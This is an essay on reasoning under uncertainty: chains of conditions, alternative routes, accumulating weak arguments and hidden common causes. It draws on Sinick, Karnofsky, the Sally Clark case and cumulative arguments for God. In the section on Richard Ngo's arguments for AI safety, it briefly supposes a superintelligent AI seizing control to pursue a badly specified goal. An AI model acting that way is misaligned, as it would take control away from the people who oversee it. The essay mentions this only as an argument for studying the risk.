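# Chains of assumptions and many weak arguments in AI safety research: when each helps and when it misleads

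## How chains, alternatives and accumulated evidence combine

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Researchers often have to judge claims that rest on several uncertain points. A forecast of catastrophe may list six things that must all come true, while a warning may list many separate ways for a project to go wrong. A safety plan may rely on several imperfect checks, and a belief about the future may rest on a dozen considerations, none convincing alone. Writers disagree about how much confidence such claims deserve. Some hold that splitting a prediction into stages and multiplying the probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, while others hold that refusing to multiply hides how many assumptions a prediction rests on.

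Researchers rely on such reasoning because the systems that concern them most do not exist yet, so nobody can run a test that would settle the question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, describes an "evidence dilemma". The law firm Wiggin summarises this as the technology moving quickly while evidence about new risks and remedies arrives slowly. Even for existing systems, tests before release do not always predict behaviour in use, according to CADE's summary of the survey, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

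Four situations can each be written as a list, but they call for different arithmetic. A flood in the market square of a river town illustrates all four. The flood needs several conditions if it happens only when heavy rain falls, the ground is already wet and the embankment gives way. It can happen in several ways if the water could come from the river, a burst reservoir or the sea. A rising gauge upstream, a storm forecast and a fisherman's unease are several arguments for the conclusion that a flood is coming, but none of them would cause it. If the town has an embankment, a barrier and pumps, it has several safeguards, and the square stays dry unless all of them fail.

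### Conditions that must all hold

A conjunctive claim is true only if every one of several conditions holds. Its probability comes from the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A is true. Orloff and Bloom's notes for an introductory MIT course, *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, illustrate it with two cards drawn from a pack. The chance that the first card is a spade is 13 in 52, or 1 in 4. If it is, 12 of the remaining 51 cards are spades. The chance that both cards are spades is therefore 1/4 × 12/51, or about 5.9%.

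Longer chains work the same way. Each new step adds a factor, which the forecaster estimates assuming all the earlier steps have held. Five steps at 80% each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, or about 33%, so the whole chain is about twice as likely to fail as to hold.

Much of the difficulty with chains is that each step's probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. A drug company might give its new product a 50% chance of approval by the regulator and a 50% chance that insurers will agree to pay for it. If the regulator does approve it, the trial results were probably good, and good results will sway the insurers too, so their agreement might then be 90% likely. The chance of both is therefore 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Someone who estimated each step on its own would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 25%, which is too low because it ignores what approval implies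 about the trial results.

People tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain will hold, even when they know the probability of each step. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article on errors in intuitive judgement, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describes an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its probability of winning was 48% and the first bet's was 50%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the 90% and do not adjust far enough down.

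Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for numerical estimates of the probability of events made up of three independent parts. Fewer than half of the respondents gave the whole event a probability no higher than that of its least likely part. The parts in these experiments were independent, and participants in the marble bets could see the odds. A forecaster who has to guess the probability of each stage can make other errors, including guessing too low.

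### Several ways to the same result

A disjunctive claim is true if any one of several conditions holds. Simple addition will not do here. Five routes at 20% each would add up to 100%, because the sum counts more than once every case in which two or more routes come off. The easier way is to find the chance that every route fails, and take that away from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(none)

If the five routes are independent and each fails with probability 80%, all five fail with probability 33%, so at least one succeeds with probability 67%.

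This 33% matches the earlier figure because a single calculation gives the probabilities of both success and failure. A project that needs five steps fails if any one of them fails, so "the project succeeds" is a conjunctive claim and "the project fails" is a disjunctive one. In general, the denial of a conjunctive claim is disjunctive, and vice versa. Anyone can therefore move a dispute from one form to the other by talking about failure instead of success.

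Bar-Hillel's experiment also included a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is only 10% red. The chance of winning is 52%, which is 100% minus the earlier 48%. Most people preferred the even bet, so they underrated this disjunctive event, just as they had overrated the conjunctive one. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that planners will be too hopeful about developing a new product, because it needs a series of things to go right. They also concluded that people will underestimate the risk of failure in a nuclear reactor or a human body, which can break down through any of its essential parts.

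Whether a claim is conjunctive or disjunctive does not settle how probable it is. A claim that needs five steps at 99% each is about 95% likely, while one that needs any of five independent routes at 1% each is less than 5% likely. AI safety writers have built models of both kinds. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, with Nate Soares's, in which any one of several conditions would be enough.

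The EA Forum page describes both as simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%, C has a probability of 10%, and all three are independent. The first route then has a probability of 25%, and the disaster has a probability of 1 − (0.75 × 0.9), or 32.5%. A long list of routes can also make a disaster seem more likely than it is if each route has conditions of its own. If five independent routes each need two independent conditions, and each condition has a probability of 20%, then each route has a probability of 4% and the chance of at least one occurring is 18%. Mistaking the 20% for the probability of a whole route would give 67%.

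### Evidence that accumulates

Conditions and arguments pull in opposite directions. One more condition can never raise the probability of a conjunctive claim, while one more good argument for a claim does raise it. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false; a probability of two thirds is odds of 2 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, derive the rule for combining them:

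new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and there are three independent arguments for it, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Each argument doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1, which is a probability of about 89%. Weaker arguments can have a similar effect if there are enough of them. One argument that is only 1.2 times as probable if the claim is true raises the probability from 50% to about 55%, but ten independent arguments of that strength raise it to about 86%.

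The starting point matters as much as the evidence. If the odds had begun at 1 to 100, the same three arguments would have brought the claim to only 7%. Orloff and Bloom give a medical example with illustrative figures. Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, affects 1 person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common among people who have it, and a type of wrist looseness is nine times as common. Having both signs multiplies a person's odds of having the disease by 90, but the chance is still only 0.6%.

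The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If the same person has the eye problems but a normal wrist, the two findings almost cancel, because a normal wrist is nine times as common among people without the disease. A writer who collects ten arguments for a claim and none against it has left part of the evidence out of the calculation.

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce described this kind of support in 1868, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*. He complained that Descartes had replaced the many-sided argument of the Middle Ages with "a single thread of inference". Peirce thought philosophy should imitate the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of its arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. Its reasoning should be like a cable rather than a chain, with fibers that "may be ever so slender", provided that there are enough of them and they are closely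 connected.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid had already used the image in 1785, in the essay that a modernised edition prints as *Reasoning* (2006). He compared probable reasoning to a rope of slender fibres, none of which could bear the load alone. Two years before Peirce, the English judge Chief Baron Pollock told the jury in *Regina v Exall And Others* that circumstantial evidence is more like a rope of several cords than a chain.

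Reid and Peirce both repeat the proverb that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. A chain of uncertain steps is weaker than its weakest link. In the chain of five steps, each step is 80% likely to hold, but the whole chain is only 33% likely to hold.

### Independence and common causes

Two events are independent when learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. In Orloff and Bloom's everyday example of a failure of independence, a person hears the same "fact" from several people, grows more confident each time, and then discovers that they all got it from one source. That source is a common cause, a single hidden fact that makes several arguments, steps or safeguards succeed or fail together.

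The outcome of a British murder trial partly depended on this point. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark of killing her two infant sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500. Squaring applies the product rule with the plain probability of a second death instead of its probability given the first. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Peter Green called the calculation invalid. He wrote that unknown genetic or environmental factors might well run in a family and make a second death much more likely after a first.

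Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, redid Meadow's calculation using the rate for all families, 1 in 1,303. She also used the mathematician Ray Hill's estimate that siblings of a cot-death victim face 10 to 22 times the average risk, which makes the chance of a second death roughly 1 in 100. This puts the chance of two deaths in one family at about 1 in 130,000. Much of the gap from Meadow's figure comes from the different starting rate. Squaring 1 in 1,303 would have given 1 in 1.7 million, so the link between the deaths accounts for a factor of about 13.

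Even the corrected figure is not the chance that Clark was innocent, because double murders are rare too. The Royal Statistical Society insisted on comparing how probable the deaths are under each explanation. Even with a guess for the probability of double murder that she thought too high, Joyce found innocence more than twice as likely as guilt on the statistics alone. The Court of Appeal later quashed the conviction.

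In the Clark case, the common cause made a combination of events more probable. In other cases a common cause has the opposite effect, and the size of the effect varies considerably. The table compares full independence with the opposite extreme, in which a single hidden fact determines every outcome.

| Situation | Each part | Result if independent | Result if one hidden fact decides all |
|---|---|---|---|
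| An event needs five conditions | 80% likely | 33% | 80% |
| An event can happen in five ways | 20% likely | 67% | 20% |
| Three arguments support a claim that starts at even odds | Twice as probable if the claim is true | 89% | 67% |
| Harm occurs only if five safeguards all fail | 20% likely to fail | 0.03% | 20% |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several arguments requires the arguments to be independent given that the claim is true, and also given that it is false. They can still be correlated overall, because signs of a true claim tend to occur together. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a drawer with five dice, of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Somebody picks one at random and rolls it twice. A 7 on the first roll rules out the two smallest dice, which raises the chance of an 11 on the second roll from 2.7% to 3.7%. If you already know which die was picked, the first roll doesn't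 change the chances for the second. Three flood forecasts that all use the same rain gauge fail the condition, since a faulty gauge would produce three false alarms in dry weather.

This kind of overlap is hard to notice because it feels like confirmation. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people trust a prediction more when all the information behind it agrees. But information agrees most often when it is redundant, and redundant information produces less accurate predictions than independent information of the same quality.

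Even slight dependence between safeguards can greatly increase the chance that they all fail. Suppose each of the five in the table still fails 20% of the time, but there is a 5% chance of a power cut that disables them all. Harm then gets through at least 5% of the time, more than 150 times as often as it would if the safeguards were independent. Adding a sixth safeguard on the same power supply would not reduce that 5%.

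## Choosing a college major: many weak arguments against one strong one

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an essay in 2013 about a change in how he formed opinions. He had spent a lot of time on whether donors should fund work to reduce the risks from AI, looking for one argument strong enough to settle the question. Any such argument needed several inputs, such as a view of what kind of AI people would build by default. His views kept changing as new evidence came in, and they did not become more stable over time.

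Meanwhile he noticed that, on questions without clear-cut evidence, new information confirmed some people's opinions more often than it confirmed his. Some of their arguments were so weak that he could not see why they mentioned them. He eventually concluded that these people relied on many independent weak arguments and took the position that the arguments supported as a group. He called this approach "many weak arguments" and his old one "one relatively strong argument". He thanked Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, whose "cluster thinking" is a related method, for helping him see the difference.

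Sinick thought the old method left out evidence that did not fit the main line of reasoning. It also made his views fragile, because one new fact could force him to rethink the whole argument. And outside mathematics and the hard sciences, an argument that looks strong is often much weaker, because the model behind it may be wrong.

A commenter on the essay suggested the age of the Earth as an example. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was between 20 and 400 million years old. Geologists had only looser evidence, such as the slow build-up of sediment, but many of them thought the Earth must be older. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's calculation was sound given his assumption that the Earth cools like a solid block, but that assumption was wrong.

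### Six arguments about earnings

Sinick's worked example was the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a person's expected earnings on average. He gave six arguments for it and answered each one.

| Argument | Counterargument |
|---|---|
| Graduates in engineering, computer science, economics and similar subjects earn more | They may have been abler or better connected to begin with |
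| Outside medicine, law and management, the best-known high-paying jobs are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills | School mathematics may be enough for those jobs, and harsher grading may keep a student out of medical or law school |
| These majors attract intelligent students, so the degree signals intelligence to employers | Graduates can show intelligence in other ways, and low grades send the opposite signal |
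| Quantitative subjects test students' beliefs against objective results, which improves their thinking in general | Earnings may depend more on social connections, and a heavy workload leaves less time to make them |
| Conventional wisdom supports the claim | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the same earnings figures |
| Sinick's clever friends enjoy disputing conventional wisdom, and none had disputed this | They dispute only a few of the many things they could |

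Sinick then supposed that each argument had a 50% chance of being outweighed by its counterarguments, independently of the others. The probability that all six would be outweighed was about 1.5%. He settled on about 90% confidence rather than 98.5% because the counterarguments overlapped. For example, the point about low grades appears twice. He thought 90% was enough to act on.

For comparison, Sinick also wrote out a single connected argument. It starts from the premise that high-paying jobs need some quantitative skill. A student who lacks that skill can acquire it by taking a quantitative major, and a student who already has it may need the degree to prove it to employers. Either student gives up free time and probably gets lower marks. Sinick found this argument less helpful than the list because it blurs separate lines of evidence and drops some of them. Its advantage is that individual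 students can use it to see which factors matter in their own case. A student who is already good at mathematics and wants to be a lawyer learns little from a claim about the average.

### Recalculating the 1.5%

The 1.5% figure is one half multiplied by itself six times, or 1 in 64, which is the probability that all six arguments fail. It equals the probability that the claim is false only if any one surviving argument would prove the claim, and most of these could not. For example, even if employers treat a mathematics degree as a sign of intelligence, the degree could still lower earnings if the harm from poor grades outweighed the benefit of the signal.

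A model by the philosopher Alexander Pruss shows what would justify a figure like this. Pruss (2015), in *Counting up arguments*, considers arguments that are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Each one has a single doubtful premise with a 50% chance of being true, and before anyone discovers the arguments, all the premises and the conclusion are independent. With m arguments for a conclusion and n against it, the probability of the conclusion is:

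2^m / (2^m + 2^n)

The formula comes from counting combinations. With six arguments for a claim and none against, the claim can be false only if all six premises are false, which is one combination. If the claim is true, the premises can be true or false in any of 64 combinations. All 65 are equally likely, so the claim has a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. Three equally good arguments on the other side would lower it to 89%. Pruss calls this a toy model, and it does not fit Sinick's list, because the arguments on that list are not valid in this sense.

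Likelihood ratios suit such arguments better, since they allow an argument to support a claim without proving it. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue that Bayesian probability can serve as a general standard for argument strength. Suppose each of Sinick's arguments has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Six independent arguments of that strength multiply the odds by 1.5^6, or about 11.4, and turn even odds into 92%. So Sinick's 90% is reasonable if the arguments are independent and each has about that strength.

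Some of his counterarguments should also count as evidence against the claim. If quantitative majors lower students' grades and leave them less time to make connections, those are reasons to expect lower earnings. Counting them as two opposing arguments of the same strength reduces the 92% to 84%.

### One cause behind all the arguments

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Conventional wisdom about majors probably comes from the earnings figures, as Sinick says, and the same figures may explain why his friends didn't dispute it. One reader objected that the argument about high-paying jobs overlaps with the earnings figures too. If all four count as one argument, only three independent arguments remain, and the same ratio of 1.5 for each gives 77%.

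Sinick thought that when careful people go wrong with many weak arguments, it is usually because one selection effect influences all of them. He imagined an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the business plan looks good and the founders are impressive. A bubble could explain all four facts. The sector may be growing because money is pouring in, the colleagues may not have recognised the bubble either, the ideas in circulation may make the plan look better than it is, and talented people may be joining because everyone else is.

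Suppose someone checks six considerations, each with a 0.8 probability of favouring the claim if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each favourable result doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the considerations are independent, six favourable results multiply the odds by 64, raising the probability from 50% to 98%.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a selection effect would make all six favourable whether or not the claim is true. The probability of seeing six favourable results becomes:

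- if the claim is true: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^6 = 0.336
- if the claim is false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4^6 = 0.104

The likelihood ratio falls from 64 to about 3.2, and the probability of the claim falls from 98% to 76%. Six favourable results are quite unlikely without a selection effect, so seeing them raises the chance that there is one from 10% to about 45%.

Finding more arguments does not solve the problem. After about four, each additional favourable result makes the claim less probable, because complete agreement is increasingly likely to be due to the selection effect.

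| Considerations checked, all favourable | Probability if independent | Probability with a 10% chance of a selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 4 | 94% | 79% |
| 6 | 98% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 52% |

In this model, five favourable results out of six are better evidence for the claim than six out of six, because the unfavourable result rules out the selection effect. The probability of the claim is then 91%. Real selection effects would let some contrary evidence through, so a single exception would be less reassuring in practice.

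*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. In experiments where people watched a simulated crime and then tried to pick out the culprit, witnesses identified a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. The paper combines these rates with a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% probable. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

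According to the Talmud, ancient Jewish law freed a defendant if the judges of the Sanhedrin voted unanimously to convict him of a capital crime. The court had 23 members for ordinary capital cases. In the line-up model of Gunn and colleagues, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above 50%.

Sinick advised the investor to look at how each argument might fail. If they would all fail for the same reason, they amount to little evidence even together, but if they would fail for different reasons, they are probably independent and the investor should go ahead. The advice is useful, but it requires the investor to think of the bubble first. It also requires the careful analysis that Sinick associated with the single strong argument, and he came to recommend using both methods together.

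### Objections to Sinick's method

The essay drew many comments, and Sinick answered some of them in a second post. A commenter writing as Unnamed pointed out that people can easily invent weak arguments for the side they already favour, whereas wanting something to be true doesn't make it easier to prove. Sinick agreed that this was a weakness, though a smaller one than it seemed. He said people should list the weak arguments on both sides and compare them, and ask their opponents for arguments when the stakes are high. He had never meant that someone could pick a position, collect arguments for it and declare it true.

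Another commenter thought that whether people find an argument for a claim depends more on whether they believe the claim than on whether it is true. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so finding an argument would be almost no evidence for the claim. Sinick suggested first asking what the world would look like if the claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and only then checking them. This is a better safeguard than listing arguments on both sides, because the predictions that fail stay on the list.

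His own example did not follow this procedure. He started by thinking the claim about majors was probably true, and he listed no separate arguments against it. He replied that a true claim should have more arguments in its favour, and that no reader had offered any against it beyond his own counterarguments. But his readers were mostly discussing his method, so their silence about graduate earnings is not strong evidence.

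Unnamed also objected that the arguments people hear depend on their social circles. Someone who lives among supporters of one party hears dozens of weak arguments for its policies and few for the other side's. That person might do better to compare the best argument on each side and ignore the rest. Published research has the same problem when the same four researchers produced most of the studies that support a claim, because any reason to doubt the researchers is a reason to doubt all of those studies. Sinick accepted these as serious weaknesses.

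Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, objected to another of Sinick's examples, which concerned the physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose has argued that consciousness depends on processes that no computer could carry out. Sinick had strong arguments against this view and would once have dismissed it. He now thought he should give it some credence, because Penrose is one of the great physicists of his time and great physicists are often right.

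Yudkowsky replied that Penrose is wrong, so Sinick had chosen an example in which his method moved him towards a false belief. He added that it would be easy to produce many weak arguments against Penrose, and that Sinick seemed not to have looked for them. Sinick conceded that the weak arguments together do count against Penrose. He said the example illustrated a separate point, that an argument with a small chance of being right deserves a small amount of weight. He compared this to wearing a seat belt on a journey that will almost certainly be safe.

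Sinick's narrower point is right, because evidence can raise the probability of a false claim without misleading anyone much. Suppose Penrose's theory starts with a probability of 0.1%, and his support for it is five times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. The theory's probability then rises to about 0.5%, which is still very unlikely. But this example involves weighing one argument properly, so it is little evidence about whether relying on many weak arguments works.

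### Leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion had been having a similar debate for decades. Antony Flew, an atheist for most of his career, compared failed arguments for God's existence to leaky buckets, saying that if one will not hold water, there is no reason to think that ten will. Poole, in *The New Atheism*, later used the comparison against atheist writers, accusing them of offering ten defective arguments as though they were persuasive together.

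The British philosopher Richard Swinburne answered that ten leaky buckets jammed together can hold water if their holes do not line up. Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2009) quotes his complaint about the "divide and rule" technique of philosophers who show that each argument for God fails to prove the conclusion and then declare that the arguments fail. He wrote that no single piece of evidence for general relativity makes it very probable, but that all the pieces together make it quite probable.

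Swinburne called an argument "C-inductive" if it raises the probability of its conclusion, and "P-inductive" if it makes the conclusion more probable than not, as exapologist (2007) explains in *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*. He held that several arguments for God are C-inductive and that together they form a P-inductive one, but he did not claim that any of them was a proof. *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis* counts six arguments for God in Swinburne's book and one against.

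Flew is right about arguments that rest on a plain mistake. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten of them still multiply to 1. Swinburne is right about arguments that only fall short of proof, since each has a ratio above 1 and ten of them can multiply to strong evidence. Sinick's first argument keeps a ratio above 1 despite the objection that correlation is not causation, because a link between quantitative majors and high earnings is still more likely if the majors raise earnings than if they do not.

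Jonathan West, commenting on the review, argues that Swinburne's probabilities are made up and that changing a few of them would make God's existence improbable. The calculation about college majors has the same weakness. If each of the six arguments has a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the result drops from 92% to 75%, because small errors in the same direction compound, as they do in a chain of stages.

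Some collections of arguments that look cumulative are really chains. Law (2017), in *A cumulative case for existence of God*, imagines a prosecutor who argues that someone killed Johnson, that the killer was human, had two legs, spoke English and wore clothes, and finally that the killer was McLatchie. The early steps are easy to establish, but they barely support the last one, which is the only one that implicates McLatchie. If it fails, the prosecutor has no case. In a real cumulative case, losing one argument weakens the conclusion, but the other arguments still support it.

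Swinburne has also had to answer the opposite objection. In *Revelation* he argued for the central doctrines of Christianity, which requires first showing that God exists and then establishing further claims on that basis. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected that the probability dwindles with each claim. Swinburne disputes this in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. Many pieces of evidence can therefore jointly support a claim that is itself only one step in a longer chain.

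### Whether weak arguments persuade people

In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), psychologists Obermaier and Koch tested what happens when a speaker adds weak arguments to a strong one. They ran four experiments, with 566 people in the final analyses. Participants read a short invented text, such as a local politician's post in favour of renovating a cultural centre. Some saw only a strong argument, while others saw it after three or four weaker ones. They then rated the proposal on a five-point scale. Either the participants or separate groups of students also rated the strength of each argument.

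| Proposal | Rated strength of the milder arguments (out of 5) | Support with the strong argument alone | Support with the milder arguments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.1 to 3.3 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rebuilding a railway line | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health check | 1.5 to 1.8 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Annual health check | 3.2 to 3.5 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

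To explain why the first two experiments gave opposite results, Obermaier and Koch proposed that moderately strong arguments increase support and clearly weak ones reduce it. The health check experiment tested both kinds and confirmed this. The texts always put the milder arguments first, and the topics mattered little to most participants, so the effect might differ in a debate that people care about.

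By the rules of probability, a useless argument should leave confidence unchanged. The weakest reasons for the health check included a free video about cholesterol and a break from daily routine. People who read them alongside a good reason ended up less favourable to the check than people who read the good reason alone. They may have averaged the arguments when they should have added them, or they may have thought less of a clinic that would advertise itself this way. The experiments did not test which explanation was right.

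Even good arguments can put people off if there are too many of them. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes three experiments that Catapano ran with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala. In one, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons to try a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the writer was more expert but also more biased. These impressions had opposite effects, so the extra reasons improved opinions of the brand only slightly and didn't make people more interested in trying it. In another experiment, with 374 people, ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer did no better than one.

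Earlier research had mostly found that more arguments persuade more. In one study that Catapano describes, mock jurors were more willing to convict when the prosecution gave more arguments. In another, students read three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Students with little at stake found nine more convincing whatever their quality, while students with more at stake read carefully and found nine weak arguments less convincing than three. All these experiments measure persuasion, not truth. Still, a reader who suspects that a long list comes from a biased writer is allowing for a selection effect, as the calculation about the six considerations does.

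### Many arguments for AI safety

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar suspicion about his own field in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). At a conference that year he was struck by how much people's reasons for working on the problem differed. He counted at least six serious arguments:

- A superintelligent AI that pursued a badly specified goal would seize control in order to achieve it.
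- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted an AI to do, they would not know how to build one that tried to do it.
- AI systems built with familiar methods could come to run the economy, while competition punished any company that slowed down to make them safer.
- No human being could be trusted with the power that such an AI would provide, at least over very long periods.
- People could use AI to invent weapons or entrench a dictatorship, and errors in large AI-run projects could be catastrophic.
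- Anything likely to affect the world so much is worth trying to steer.

Ngo accepted that more arguments generally make a conclusion more likely, but he thought their quality mattered much more than their number. He saw the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, because a field that keeps its conclusions while its reasons change may be looking for ways to justify what it already believes. Most of the six also grew out of the argument about badly specified goals, which critics had since partly disputed.

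Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma* gives a reason to view a steady supply of arguments more favourably. People who stop arguing appear to have run out of evidence, so continuing to argue is weak evidence of being right. But this gives both sides an incentive to argue indefinitely, and the more they argue regardless of the evidence, the less their persistence counts as evidence.

Many weak arguments can also count against a claim when strong ones should have been easy to find. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that another piece of weak evidence can lower the probability of a hypothesis. Many weak results suggest that many people have investigated the hypothesis, and if it were true, some of them should have found stronger evidence. This is a greater problem for the claim about college majors than for Ngo's six arguments. Researchers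 can compare the earnings of students who narrowly gained or missed a place on a course, but in 2019 nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligent AI.

Ngo credited the researcher Beth Barnes with a counterexample to his own worry. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a person might have feared that governments would use such weapons deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. A movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have had as many motives as AI safety researchers do now, but its overall concern would still have been justified.

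The nuclear fears were about separate ways for things to go wrong, so the claim that nuclear weapons are dangerous is disjunctive. A danger that can arise in several ways will produce several arguments, so having several doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is rationalising. The same is true of some of Ngo's six arguments, since an AI with the wrong goals and a dictator with an obedient AI are different disasters. It is more worrying when people drop one argument for a particular disaster and adopt another for the same disaster, without becoming less confident in between.

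## Choosing between charities: one model or several

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had to compare charities whose aims had almost nothing in common, such as distributing bed nets and funding research on climate change. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes two ways to make such decisions. Someone using sequence thinking relies on a single model of the world, splits the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever conclusion the guesses jointly imply. Someone using cluster thinking, which resembles Sinick's method, consults several models, some as crude as "this plan resembles others that went badly". They work out which option is best under each model and weigh the results, limiting the influence of the uncertain ones.

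### A vaccine charity and a space charity

Karnofsky imagined a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds of colonising space. A donor who is a sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, counting space colonisation as equal to some number of lives, and then discounts both estimates.

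| Reason for the discount | Vaccine charity | Space charity |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate may be wrong | 50% | 95% |
| The organisation may not be competent | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity | none | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccine one have a better record | none | 95% |
| Share of the original estimate left | 25% | 0.0125% |

In Karnofsky's example, the space charity still comes out ahead. He gives no original estimates, but for this to happen the space charity's must have been more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. A donor can easily reach such a ratio, because a colonised galaxy might hold trillions of people. If the original estimate were a million times the vaccine charity's, the space charity would still be 500 times better after the discounts. Together the discounts cut the space charity's estimate 8,000-fold, but guesses about how many people might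 one day live in space can differ by far more than that.

A cluster thinker starts from the same calculations and facts. The vaccine charity's good result counts heavily in its favour because the estimate is unlikely to be badly wrong, while the space charity's result counts for little because it is so uncertain. The vaccine charity also seems better run, experts seem to prefer it, and similar charities have done well. The cluster thinker is fairly confident of all three points and chooses the vaccine charity. In cluster thinking, a highly uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

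Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, thought that enormous gaps between causes often come from making the most ambitious case for only one of them. A fair comparison would include, for example, the effects of vaccinating children on later generations. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps. But a donor would have to guess the size of such effects too, and he thought differences between reasonable guesses could still outweigh everything else.

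### Robustness and regression to normality

Karnofsky calls an estimate robust if more information or a better model probably wouldn't change it much. A precise estimate isn't necessarily robust, since a calculation to three decimal places can rest on guesses.

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) compares two chances to win $100. One pays out if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays out if an unfamiliar business goes public. The investor guesses that this is 60% likely, then lowers the estimate to 50% to be cautious. Both chances have an expected value of $50, but only the estimate for the coin is robust. If two thirds of the investor's past bets have lost money, that record is a reason to doubt the guess about the business, but hardly a reason to doubt the estimate for the coin.

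Karnofsky uses "regression to normality" to mean that the stranger an argument's practical implications are, the more robust it must be before anyone acts on it. He gives the example of a drunk person who has concluded that jumping from a height would be a good idea. The person could trust the conclusion less because they are drunk, but they would still be drunk when deciding how much less to trust it. A firm limit on how far unusual reasoning can override normal behaviour is therefore safer. Karnofsky accepts that this rule can also encourage conformity with very bad beliefs.

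He objects to a particular way of avoiding overconfidence. A donor hears that a charity might save 10^50 lives, feels too unsure to put the probability below one in a million, and concludes that the charity saves 10^44 lives on average. The donor is now certain that the charity is overwhelmingly valuable, despite having started with almost no knowledge about it. He does not recommend treating uncertain probabilities as low ones.

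In Pascal's mugging, a related puzzle, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an astronomical benefit in return. Karnofsky would not give $1 to a stranger who promised to save N lives with it, but he would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, since that saves ten lives on average.

### Calculating the limit

In the simplest version of his method, each model gives an estimate e of an action's value, with a standard deviation u that measures how far the estimate might move if someone improved the model. For two models:

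combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Suppose we estimate from the record of similar charities that a charity is worth 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1, but a speculative calculation gives a much higher value.

| Speculative estimate | Its standard deviation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.000001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 |
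| 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 |
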